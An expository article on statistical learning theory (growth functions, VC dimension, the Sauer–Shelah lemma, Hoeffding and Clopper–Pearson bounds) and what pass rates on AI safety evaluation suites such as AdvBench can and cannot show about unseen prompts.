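# The growth function and VC dimension as limits on what safety evaluation pass rates show about unseen prompts

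## Safety evaluation suites, pass rates and unseen prompts

A safety evaluation suite is a fixed set of prompts and a judge, which is a person or program that marks each of a model's responses as a pass or a fail. The model is usually a large language model, and many of the prompts ask for something it should refuse, such as help with a crime. Developers run suites before they release a model and report its pass rate, the share of prompts it passed. After release, people will send the model prompts that no suite contains, and the pass rate matters mostly for what it implies about those prompts.

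Statistical learning theory deals with the same kind of inference, from a rule's error rate on a sample to its error rate on new cases. The growth function counts the different patterns of passes and fails that a class of models can produce on a given number of prompts. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a single number that limits how fast this count can grow. Both measure the flexibility of a whole class of models, so an evaluator testing one finished model on a fresh set of prompts doesn't need them.

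### What a pass rate estimates

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is a typical suite. It holds 520 instructions that ask for harmful behaviour, and researchers still use it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to steer models from flat refusals towards constructive alternatives, includes it among its tests. The judge checks whether the model complied. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, an attack succeeds, and the model fails that prompt, if the response carries out the requested behaviour.

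Suppose a model passes 510 of the 520 prompts. Its measured pass rate is about 98.1 percent. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly or only on a binary pass/fail rate like this one, typically with no confidence interval.

The quantity of interest is the true pass rate, the probability that the model passes a fresh prompt drawn from a stated distribution D. D specifies which prompts can occur and how often. It might be all requests that a chatbot received last month, each equally likely, or the output of a program that writes requests for malicious code. The same model can have a high true pass rate under one distribution and a low one under another, so a true pass rate is meaningful only when D is specified.

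The two rates are linked by independent sampling, which means that the evaluator draws each prompt from D at random, without regard to the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and the rest of the theory depends on it. An evaluator who picks 520 requests at random from a large log satisfies it well enough. AdvBench does not, because its makers assembled a list and did not sample from a stated D. Suites also tend to be built from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, and a model that fails one prompt in such a family will often fail others in it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average family size and ρ the correlation within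 a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the divisor is 3.4 and the equivalent number is about 153. Any interval for AdvBench that treats its prompts as 520 independent draws therefore describes a best case.

### One model, finished before the draw

If an evaluator draws m prompts independently from D after the developers have stopped changing the model, each prompt has the same probability p of producing a failure, where p is the true failure rate (one minus the true pass rate). The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution. The measured failure rate has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m) (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*).

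An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 turns this into a guarantee that holds for every value of p:

Pr( |measured pass rate − true pass rate| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

Here ε is the error the evaluator will tolerate. Each prompt scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and s is any positive number. By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k), the chance that the average score lies ε or more above its mean is at most e^(−smε) times the expected value of e^(s(total score − its mean)). Because the prompts are independent, that expectation is a product of m factors, one for each prompt, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because scores lie between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most e^(−smε + ms²/8). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²). The same argument gives the same bound for averages that are too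 low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

Let δ be the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives 737.8, so 738 prompts suffice. AdvBench's 520 prompts would give an error of about 0.06. The number of prompts required grows with the inverse square of the error, so an error of 0.01 takes 18,445 prompts. The 95 percent refers to the draw of the prompts. If evaluators drew many suites of the same size from D and computed an interval from each, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true pass rate.

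Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for a model that fails half the time, when results vary most from suite to suite. This makes it far too cautious for the models safety evaluators mostly test, which fail rarely. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, is less cautious for these models. After k failures in m prompts, its upper limit is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least δ. Software computes this limit from the beta distribution. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the interval to AI agents that modify themselves and gives the version for successes, in which the lower limit on the true pass rate after k passes in m trials is the δ-quantile of Beta(k, m − k + 1).

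With no failures the calculation fits on one line. A model with failure rate p passes all m prompts with probability (1 − p)^m, and the upper limit is the p that makes this equal to δ. For 520 prompts and δ = 0.05,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057,

or about one in 174. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality would allow a failure rate of 5.4 percent on the same evidence, more than nine times as high. A single failure in 520 raises the exact limit to about 0.9 percent, and five failures raise it to about 2 percent.

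Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the zero-failure limit is close to 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medicine has used it for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a death or complication. The common alternative, an estimate plus or minus two standard deviations, gives an interval of zero width when no failures are observed, because the estimated standard deviation is zero. The evaluator then appears to have proved that the model never fails. Langford therefore recommends the exact interval.

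### Which failure rates a clean result can rule out

An evaluator can also run the zero-failure calculation in reverse, by assuming a failure rate and calculating how often a model with that rate would pass every prompt. Kaur does this for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A model that fails one prompt in a hundred would pass them all only 0.5 percent of the time. At one in a thousand, it would pass them all 59 percent of the time, and at one in ten thousand, 95 percent. Keeping this chance below 5 percent requires 299 prompts for a failure rate of one in a hundred and roughly ten times as many for each tenfold drop in the rate, reaching 299,572 at one in a hundred thousand.

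Kaur's main concept, the evidential ceiling, puts the matter in terms of belief. It is the largest factor by which one result, within a given testing budget, can shift the odds between two hypotheses, that the model's failure rate is unacceptably high or that it is acceptably low. Kaur mostly takes the low rate to be half the high one, because safety reports often announce an improvement of that size. If the high rate is p and the low one p/2, a clean result on m prompts multiplies the odds of the high rate by

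[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^m.

If p is one in a thousand and the suite has 520 prompts, the multiplier is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the chance of the higher one only slightly, from 50 to about 43 percent. If p is one in a hundred, the multiplier is 0.07, which is a substantial shift towards the lower rate. The table shows how many prompts each standard requires if the model passes all of them.

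| Standard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False clearance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the high rate fall by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds fall by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds should fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than a needless delay needs the last row. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every standard in the first column but only the weakest shift in belief in the second. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible limit. Within that limit, no clean result can halve the odds if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular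 hazard, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

Kaur concludes that with 520 prompts and a high rate above about 1.3 in a thousand, a clean result carries more evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is easy to over-read. At a rate of one in a hundred, the evaluator should expect about five failures, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. The two results favour different rates only when the high rate is below about 2.7 in a thousand. One reproduced failure is also close to decisive evidence that the model can produce a given harmful output at all, while a clean result on any number of prompts is only weak evidence that it can't.

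### Random responses and imperfect judges

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. Each prompt therefore has a probability of passing, and the true pass rate is the average of those probabilities over D. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) describes the process as a chain in which a prompt is drawn from the distribution, the model produces a random output given the prompt, and the judge turns the pair into a result. If the evaluator takes one response per prompt, the number of failures is still binomial and all the intervals above still hold.

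Several responses to one prompt are not independent, because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. The card reported four flagged prompts out of 328, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent at 95 percent confidence. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

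All the bounds apply to responses that the judge marks as failures, and a stricter judge gives the same model a higher failure rate. If no responses to 520 prompts are flagged, the rate of flagged responses is at most about one in 174, but if the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the limit on the rate of harmful responses is about one in 87. Evaluators need to know how much the judge misses to make this adjustment, and they often don't. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of prompts that ask for malicious code. None came with a standard measure of agreement between the raters who labelled the refusals (Fleiss' kappa or similar), and the field has no human labels for calibrating automated judges.

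### From one model to a class

These calculations don't use the number of parameters, the architecture or the training method. If a lookup table and a very large neural network have the same true failure rate, their failure counts have the same distribution, so 738 prompts work equally well for both. For this reason, Langford sets up the theory without mentioning a set of possible classifiers. Wu and colleagues also observe that evaluation by independent sampling needs no assumptions about the model's structure.

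This freedom applies only to averages over D. Wu and colleagues prove a different result for claims about every possible input, using Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) of limited size as their models. One circuit might never fail, while another fails on one short run of consecutive inputs in an enormous space. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the results will almost certainly miss the run, unless the number of tests is comparable to the number of inputs divided by the length of the run. Limiting the size of the circuits does not help, because even a small circuit can fail on such a run.

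Even for averages, the argument holds only if the model is complete before the evaluator draws the prompts. A developer who trains on the 520 prompts could in principle produce a model that refuses exactly those and complies with everything else, and its perfect score would place no limit on its failure rate. Choosing among finished models by their scores can also invalidate the argument, even if none of them trained on the prompts. Suppose a developer has 200 candidate versions, each with a true failure rate of one in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated to one another. Each has about a 0.5 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts, and the chance that at least one does is about 66 percent. If the developer releases a version that passed and reports a failure rate of at most one in 174, the report is wrong, although the same calculation would have been sound for a model picked in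 advance.

The same difficulty arises when a claim covers many models by design. A regulator might use one suite for every model that companies submit, and want all the pass rates to be accurate at once. Separate 95 percent intervals do not guarantee this, because out of a hundred models, as many as five could be expected to have a true pass rate outside their interval.

Both situations call for a guarantee that holds at once for every model in a class H, which the evaluator must specify before drawing the prompts. If H contains N models, the simplest method is to allow each of them a failure probability of δ/N. The probabilities then add up to at most δ, and the number of prompts becomes

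m = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For the same error of 0.05 and the same 95 percent confidence, a thousand models need 2,120 prompts and a million need 3,501, compared with 738 for one. The guarantee then holds for any member of H, even if the developer picks it after seeing the results. The number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of N, so it stays manageable for a list of candidates. If the weights of a network can vary continuously, however, H is infinite and the formula gives no finite answer. Yet m prompts allow at most 2^m different pass/fail patterns, however many models there are, and the evaluator cannot distinguish two models with the same pattern. The growth function counts those patterns instead of the models.

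## The growth function, shattering and the VC dimension

### Pass/fail patterns as rows of a table

A table can represent H with one row for each model, one column for each possible prompt, and a pass or fail in each cell. It may have infinitely many rows and columns. An evaluator with m prompts sees only m of the columns, and many rows look the same within them. The part of a row in those m columns is a pass/fail pattern.

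Each cell must hold one definite result. If a model's responses are random, a column can stand for a prompt together with the random numbers the model uses to answer it.

Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, gives a small example that translates into five models and three prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | pass | pass |
| B | pass | pass | fail |
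| C | pass | fail | pass |
| D | pass | fail | fail |
| E | pass | pass | pass |

Three prompts allow 2³ = 8 patterns, and this class produces five of them. The growth function, Π(m), is the largest number of distinct patterns that the models in H can produce on any m prompts. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) first count the patterns on one particular sample, which they call the index, and then take the maximum over all samples of the same size. Π(m) therefore does not depend on the distribution D, and the models may produce far fewer patterns on a suite of m prompts drawn from D.

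H shatters a set of prompts if its models produce every possible pattern of passes and fails on them. The five models above shatter prompts 2 and 3, because all four combinations of pass and fail occur in those two columns. They don't shatter prompts 1 and 2 or prompts 1 and 3, because no model fails both prompts in either pair. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, so here it is 2. If H shatters sets of every size, d is infinite. A class with one model has d = 0, because one model cannot both pass and fail the same prompt.

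To prove that d is at least k, it is enough to find one shattered set of k prompts. Proving that d is at most k is usually harder, because it requires showing that no set of k + 1 prompts is shattered. This also rules out larger sets, since a class that shatters a set also shatters all of its subsets. Schapire and Liu (2018) stress the difference in difficulty between the two proofs in *Theoretical Machine Learning*.

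If H shatters a set of prompts, a model's results on some of them don't restrict its possible results on the others. Suppose H shatters a set of 20 prompts, and a model from H is tested on 19 of them and passes them all. H contains a model that passes all 20 and another that passes the same 19 but fails the last. An evaluator who knows only the 19 results and that the tested model belongs to H can't rule out either.

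### Thresholds, intervals and half-spaces

The growth function can be calculated exactly for some simple classes. Suppose each model in H passes every prompt up to some cutoff length and fails every longer one. For m prompts of different lengths, the cutoff can fall before the shortest, after the longest or in one of the gaps between neighbours. Each of these m + 1 positions gives a different pattern of passes and failures, so Π(m) = m + 1. The VC dimension is 1 because a single prompt can pass or fail, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff makes a model fail the shorter of two prompts and pass the longer.

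Now let each model fail the prompts whose length lies between two limits and pass all the others. Its pattern contains one unbroken run of failures, or none at all. To specify a run, choose two of the m + 1 places for its ends, which can be done in m(m + 1)/2 ways. With the pattern that has no failures,

Π(m) = m(m + 1)/2 + 1.

The VC dimension is 2, because no model in the class can fail the shortest and longest of three prompts and pass the one between them. Wu and colleagues used circuits of this form, each of which fails on a single run of consecutive inputs, to show how easily a tester can miss a failure. A small VC dimension therefore does not make rare failures easy to find.

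With two features instead of one, such as prompt length and the number of earlier turns in the conversation, the VC dimension depends heavily on the shape of the failure region. If each model fails inside a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the VC dimension is 4. Among any five prompts, pick those with the smallest and largest value of each feature, at most four in total. Any rectangle that contains these also contains the rest, so no model fails only the ones picked. But if the failure region can be any convex polygon, the VC dimension is infinite. Karlin proves this by placing the prompts on a circle. For any selection of three or more, the polygon with those prompts as its corners contains no others. For smaller selections, a thin enough polygon contains only the selected prompts.

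Half-spaces extend thresholds to any number of features. Each prompt is a list of n numbers, and each model computes a weighted sum of them, subtracts a constant and passes the prompt if the result is zero or more. This class has VC dimension n + 1. It shatters the set containing the all-zero prompt and the n prompts with one feature equal to 1 and the rest 0. The constant alone determines whether a model passes the all-zero prompt, and it can be chosen to give either outcome. With the constant fixed, the outcome on each other prompt depends only on the weight of that prompt's nonzero feature, so the weights can be chosen to give any combination of passes and failures.

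No set of n + 2 prompts can be shattered. Karlin derives this from Radon's theorem, a result about convex sets, but the algebra behind that theorem is enough. Adding a 1 to the end of each prompt's list of features gives n + 2 vectors with n + 1 entries each, which must be linearly dependent. So there are numbers α₁, …, αₙ₊₂, not all zero, that add up to zero and for which the sum of αᵢ times the features of prompt i is also zero. The sum of αᵢ times the score of prompt i is then zero for every model in the class. If some model passed exactly the prompts with positive αᵢ, its scores would be at least zero on those and negative on the prompts with negative αᵢ. Every term of the sum would be zero or more, and at least one would be positive, so the sum could not be zero and no model in the class can produce that pattern.

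The exact growth function of half-spaces is

Π(m) = 2[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the plane, four prompts give 14 of the 16 patterns. If they stand at the corners of a square, the two missing patterns are those in which opposite corners agree and neighbours differ. The geometry is much older than learning theory. Cover and Efron, who count the sign patterns that linear inequalities can satisfy, credit the underlying theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and its extension to higher dimensions to Schläfli.

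A finite class of N models has at most N rows, so Π(m) is never more than N. Shattering d prompts takes 2^d different rows, so d is at most log₂ N. This gives d ≤ 9 for a thousand models and d ≤ 19 for a million. The VC dimension can be much lower than this bound. For example, a million models that differ only in their length cutoff have VC dimension 1.

### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

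In several of these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, which is one for a threshold, two for an interval and n + 1 for a half-space. Schapire and Liu warn that this is not a general rule and mention a class of sine waves that has one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

Suppose each prompt has a position x on a line, and the model with parameter a passes the prompt if sin(ax) is positive and fails it otherwise. There are m prompts, with prompt i at position 1/2^i for i from 1 to m. For any pattern of passes and fails, the model with a = πA produces that pattern, where A is 1 plus the sum of 2^i over every prompt i that the model should fail.

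This works because of the binary digits of A. When t is positive and not a whole number, sin(πt) is positive if the whole part of t is even and negative if it is odd. For prompt i, t is A/2^i, and its whole part is odd exactly when 2^i is one of the powers of two that make up A, which is exactly when the model should fail that prompt. The initial 1 makes A odd, so t is never a whole number. For example, if the model should fail the first and third of three prompts, A is 1 + 2 + 8 = 11. The three sines are −1, about 0.71 and about −0.92, as required.

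Since this works for every m, the class shatters at least one set of each size, which is all that an infinite VC dimension requires. Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, states that sine waves shatter any finite set of points on the line. This is too strong, because sin(ax) is 0 at x = 0 for every a, so the label at that point never changes.

The parameter a encodes the answer for each prompt in about one binary digit. If a computer stores a in 32 bits, the class has at most 2³² models, so its VC dimension is at most 32. The number of parameters can also greatly overstate the VC dimension. If a million parameters affect a model's results only through their sum, which sets a length cutoff, the VC dimension is 1.

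### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The VC dimension records only the largest m at which a class still produces all 2^m patterns. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that this one number limits the growth function at every larger m too. If H has VC dimension d, then for every m

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

The right-hand side is the number of ways to select at most d of the m prompts. Chan (2021), in *Sauer–Shelah lemma*, shows why this number bounds the number of patterns, using an argument due to the mathematician Alain Pajor. Pajor proved the stronger statement that any finite family of patterns shatters at least as many sets of prompts as it has members.

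The proof of Pajor's statement uses induction on the number of patterns in the family F. A family with one pattern shatters the empty set, because there is only one way to give results on no prompts. This gives one shattered set for one pattern, as the statement requires.

Suppose F has two or more patterns and the statement holds for all smaller families. Two patterns in F differ on some prompt x, so x splits F into two nonempty groups, the patterns that pass x and those that fail it. Each group is smaller than F, so it shatters at least as many sets as it has patterns. None of these sets contains x, because all the patterns in a group agree on x.

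Let T be a set that at least one group shatters. F also shatters T, because F contains that group. If only one group shatters T, then T counts once in the groups' combined total and once in F's total. If both groups shatter T, it counts twice in the combined total, but F also shatters T together with x, because every pattern on T occurs once with a pass on x and once with a fail. Neither group shatters this enlarged set, since it contains x, and different choices of T give different enlarged sets. F therefore shatters at least as many sets as the groups' combined total, which is at least the number of patterns in F. This completes the induction.

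In Karlin's example, we can split the five models by their result on prompt 1, with A in one group and B, C, D and E in the other. By itself, A shatters only the empty set. The other four shatter the empty set, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. Both groups shatter the empty set, so the whole class also shatters {1}. The class therefore shatters five sets, which equals its number of patterns.

To derive the lemma from Pajor's statement, take m prompts on which H produces the most patterns, and let F be the family of those patterns, which has Π(m) members. By the statement, F shatters at least Π(m) subsets of the m prompts. H shatters these subsets too, so none has more than d members. Only C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) subsets are that small, so Π(m) is at most this sum. Keskin (2025), in *Sauer-Shelah Lemma*, wrote out both steps for the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked them.

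For four prompts, there can be at most 1 + 4 = 5 of the 16 possible patterns if d = 1, and at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 if d = 2, by the lemma. Thresholds produce 4 + 1 = 5 patterns and intervals produce 4 × 5/2 + 1 = 11, so both classes reach the limit. Half-planes, with d = 3, produce 14 patterns, and the limit is 15. No better general bound is possible for any d, because the class of all models that fail at most d prompts reaches the limit for every m.

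### How the lemma was found

The results proved in Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) existed in draft by July 1966. The two announced them in 1968 in a three-page note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), the note defines the growth function and states the combinatorial theorem, but it omits the proof, probably for lack of space, and does not yet treat the VC dimension as a concept of its own. The journal received the full paper in May 1969 and published it in 1971.

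Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove their version by removing the last prompt. Some patterns on the first m − 1 prompts can be followed by only one result on the last prompt, either a pass or a fail, and others can be followed by both. If there are a patterns of the first kind and b of the second, H produces a + b patterns on the first m − 1 prompts and a + 2b on all m, so the last prompt adds only b patterns. If the patterns of the second kind shatter a set, H shatters that set together with the last prompt, so their VC dimension is at most d − 1. The largest possible count for m prompts and dimension d is therefore at most the count for m − 1 and d plus the count for m − 1 and d − 1. Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, which explains the binomial coefficients.

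Their bound is slightly weaker than the modern one. They express it using the smallest size at which the class shatters no set, now written d + 1, and their sum includes one extra binomial coefficient. On four prompts with d = 1, it allows ten patterns instead of five. Norbert Sauer proved the sharp version in a 1972 paper, answering a question from Paul Erdős. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, a longer account on Bottou's website, quotes Sauer's recollection that Erdős raised the question on a visit to Calgary and that the proof took a few weeks at most.

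Shelah (1972) arrived at the lemma through mathematical logic in *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories*. He states the sharp bound without proof, credits it to Micha Perles and himself jointly, and adds that Sauer proved it later and independently. Sauer told Bottou a second-hand story that Perles had proved the lemma at Shelah's request, both had then forgotten about it, and Shelah had later asked Perles to prove it again.

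Mathematicians have since found similar lemmas for judges that give more than two verdicts, using the Natarajan dimension for separate categories and the pseudo-dimension for numerical scores.

### Polynomial or exponential growth

The lemma leaves only two ways for a growth function to behave. If d is infinite, H shatters sets of every size, and Π(m) = 2^m for every m. If d is finite and at least 1, then for every m ≥ d

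Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where e ≈ 2.718. For a fixed d this is a polynomial in m.

The derivation starts by multiplying the sum in the lemma by (d/m)^d. Since d/m is at most 1, (d/m)^d is at most (d/m)^i for every i from 0 to d, so the product is at most the sum of C(m, i)(d/m)^i over the same range. Extending this sum to i = m only adds positive terms, and the longer sum equals (1 + d/m)^m by the binomial theorem. Because 1 + x is never more than e^x, this is at most e^d. Dividing by (d/m)^d gives the bound.

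No class has a growth function between the two, such as one that grows like 2^√m. Missing just one pattern on every set of some fixed size is enough to make the growth polynomial. Suppose that H shatters some set of ten prompts, but that on every set of eleven at least one of the 2,048 patterns is missing. Then d = 10, and on 1,000 prompts the class produces at most about 2.7 × 10²³ patterns, out of roughly 10³⁰¹. The simpler formula gives a limit of 2.2 × 10²⁴, about eight times as large but still a tiny share of the total. The table lists the largest number of patterns that the lemma allows.

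| Prompts, m | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 10 | d infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 616,666 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

In the bound on pass rates, the logarithm of the growth function roughly replaces the ln N used for a list of N models. A count of 2.7 × 10²³ patterns can therefore still be useful, because its natural logarithm is only about 54, compared with 693 for 2^1,000.

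A finite VC dimension limits the number of patterns only when the suite has more than d prompts. Up to that point Π(m) is exactly 2^m, the same as for a class of infinite dimension, as the first two rows for d = 10 show. Beyond it, the limit tightens gradually. With d = 10, the lemma still allows 59 percent of all patterns on 20 prompts, and for any d the share falls to one half only at m = 2d + 1. The simpler formula drops below 2^m only when m is more than about 3.1 times d. A class with d = 10,000 can produce all 2^520 patterns on some set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The lemma would not exclude half of the possible patterns until the suite had 20,001 prompts, and large language models probably have a VC dimension far above 10,000.

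## How many models a fixed set of prompts can tell apart

The results on a suite of m prompts divide H into at most Π(m) groups, one for each pass/fail pattern that occurs. In Karlin's five-model example, prompts 2 and 3 give only four groups, because models A and E pass both and only prompt 1 separates them. Two models in the same group may differ on every prompt outside the suite.

How much models with the same suite results can differ on other prompts depends on H. Suppose there are a million possible prompts, all of different lengths, and the suite contains 520 of them. If H shatters the whole million, the suite creates 2^520 groups of 2^999,480 patterns each, and a model with a perfect score could pass or fail any combination of the other prompts. If H contains only length cutoffs, where a model passes every prompt up to some length and fails all longer ones, there are just 521 groups.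 Two models in the same group have cutoffs in the same gap between neighbouring suite prompts, so they can disagree only on prompts in that gap, which on average holds about 0.2 percent of the million. A model with a perfect score then passes every prompt up to the length of the longest one in the suite.

A small growth function therefore limits how many models a suite can tell apart. If H contains 1,001 cutoffs spread evenly over the million prompts, any suite of 520 prompts leaves some of those cutoffs in the same group. But the small number of patterns is also why results on the suite carry over to other prompts.

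Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved a related result about audits of online platforms that can answer the auditor's queries and then switch to another model that gives the same answers. If the platform's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating, for example, whether two demographic groups receive favourable decisions equally often. In Godinot's experiments, models with more capacity were also harder to audit robustly.

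The number of prompts an evaluator needs depends on the goal. Identifying a model exactly is much harder than distinguishing it from models that differ on at least a share ε of prompts. To prove that a model never fails, the evaluator has to rule out every model in H that fails on even one prompt.

### Identifying a model exactly

In *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments*, Romanik and Vitter (1996) studied this problem for software testing. They asked how many inputs it takes to distinguish one program from all others in a class of programs with the same structure. They define a test set for a program p as a set of inputs such that any program in the class that agrees with p on all of them agrees with p everywhere. In machine learning, "test set" usually means held-out data. The testing complexity of the class is the smallest k for which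 every program in it has a test set of k inputs.

In a class of N programs, N − 1 inputs are always enough to tell one program from the rest, one input for each of the others. Polynomials of degree at most n need n + 1 inputs, because n + 1 values determine such a polynomial. However, a single if-then-else statement can make exact testing impossible. In Romanik and Vitter's example, each program compares two quantities, either of which can be the input x or a constant, and performs one arithmetic operation if the comparison is true and another if it is false. One program in the class checks whether 0 is less than 3, which is always true, so it outputs x + 2 for every input and never uses its other branch. For any finite test set with largest input t, the class also contains a program that outputs x + 2 when x is at most t and x − 2 otherwise. The two programs agree on the whole test set but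 differ on every input above t, so no finite test set can distinguish the first program from all the others. Real programs also contain unused branches, and no algorithm can decide in general which branches some input can reach.

For pass/fail results, learning theorists call this a teaching set, which *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (2022) defines as a set of labelled examples that only one member of the class fits. Its size can vary greatly within a class. For example, a class might contain every possible model that, on n prompts in a fixed order, fails either one unbroken run of prompts or none. Four prompts are enough to identify a model with a run of failures, namely the first and last failures and the passes on either side. The teaching set for the model that never fails must contain all n prompts, because if the evaluator skips any prompt, a model that fails only on that prompt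 gives the same results. The VC dimension of this class is 2, however large n is.

The star number, s, is a better guide here. It is the largest number of prompts for which H contains a central model and, for each prompt, another model that differs from the central one on that prompt but not on the others. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that, in the worst case, singling out one pattern on m prompts takes min(s, m) of those prompts. The star number is 2 for length cutoffs and infinite for runs of failures, where the central model is the one that never fails.

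In *Approximate Testing and Learnability*, Romanik (1992) had already proposed a weaker goal than exact identification. An approximate testing algorithm produces a finite set of examples that distinguishes one member of a class from every other member that differs from it by more than a given error. The algorithm can choose informative examples. Romanik also defined a testing dimension, a dual to the VC dimension, and used it to prove that certain classes are untestable even in this weaker sense.

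Romanik and Vitter draw the inputs at random instead. They aim to draw enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program in the class that agrees with the specification on all the inputs has an average error of at most ε. This method works well against the rival in the if-then-else example. If inputs come from a continuous distribution, the largest of 520 random inputs has on average 1/521 of the probability above it. The rival's output is off by 4 there, so its average error is about 0.008.

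Romanik and Vitter measure difficulty with the VCP-dimension, which adapts the VC dimension to programs that output numbers. A class of programs shatters a set of inputs if, for every subset, some program in the class gives positive outputs on that subset and zero or negative outputs on the rest. They calculate the dimension mainly for programs that are a sequence of n operations, each an addition, subtraction or multiplication. For these programs, the dimension is exactly n + 1 when n is 2 or 3, at least n + 1 for other n, and greater than n + 1 once n exceeds 42. Their upper bound grows roughly as n².

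Romanik and Vitter's formula for how many inputs to draw uses the pseudo-dimension, which allows a different dividing line for each input and can be much larger than the VCP-dimension. For the class of all programs with positive outputs, the VCP-dimension is 0 and the pseudo-dimension is infinite. For the program classes in their paper, though, the same upper bounds apply to both. With a pseudo-dimension of 4 and errors capped at 1, the formula requires about 81,000 random inputs to guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 with 99 percent confidence, but fewer would probably be enough. Romanik and Vitter use the theory to compare programming constructs and explicitly do not propose random testing as a method.

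### Models that differ on at least an ε share of prompts

Under a distribution D, the distance between two models is the probability that their results differ on a prompt drawn from D. An evaluator who treats models closer than ε as equivalent needs to separate only those that are further apart. David Haussler proved in the early 1990s that a class can't contain very many of these. If H has VC dimension d, and a collection of its models are all at least ε apart from one another, the collection has at most

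e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d

members, whatever D is. For a fixed d this is a polynomial in 1/ε with exponent d. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 2,960 models for d = 1, 2.4 million for d = 2 and 6.7 × 10²⁸ for d = 10. The formula can be generous. Length cutoffs have d = 1, and at most 101 of them can be 0.01 apart. But Haussler also constructed classes that contain at least roughly (1/(2eε))^d such models, so no general bound can have a smaller exponent.

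*On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2017) states the result as a covering. For any D, there is a list of at most (4e²/ε)^d models such that every model in H lies within ε of one on the list. An infinite class with finite VC dimension therefore behaves like a finite one, up to an error of ε. The paper also sketches a short proof of a slightly weaker bound, using the groups that a suite creates.

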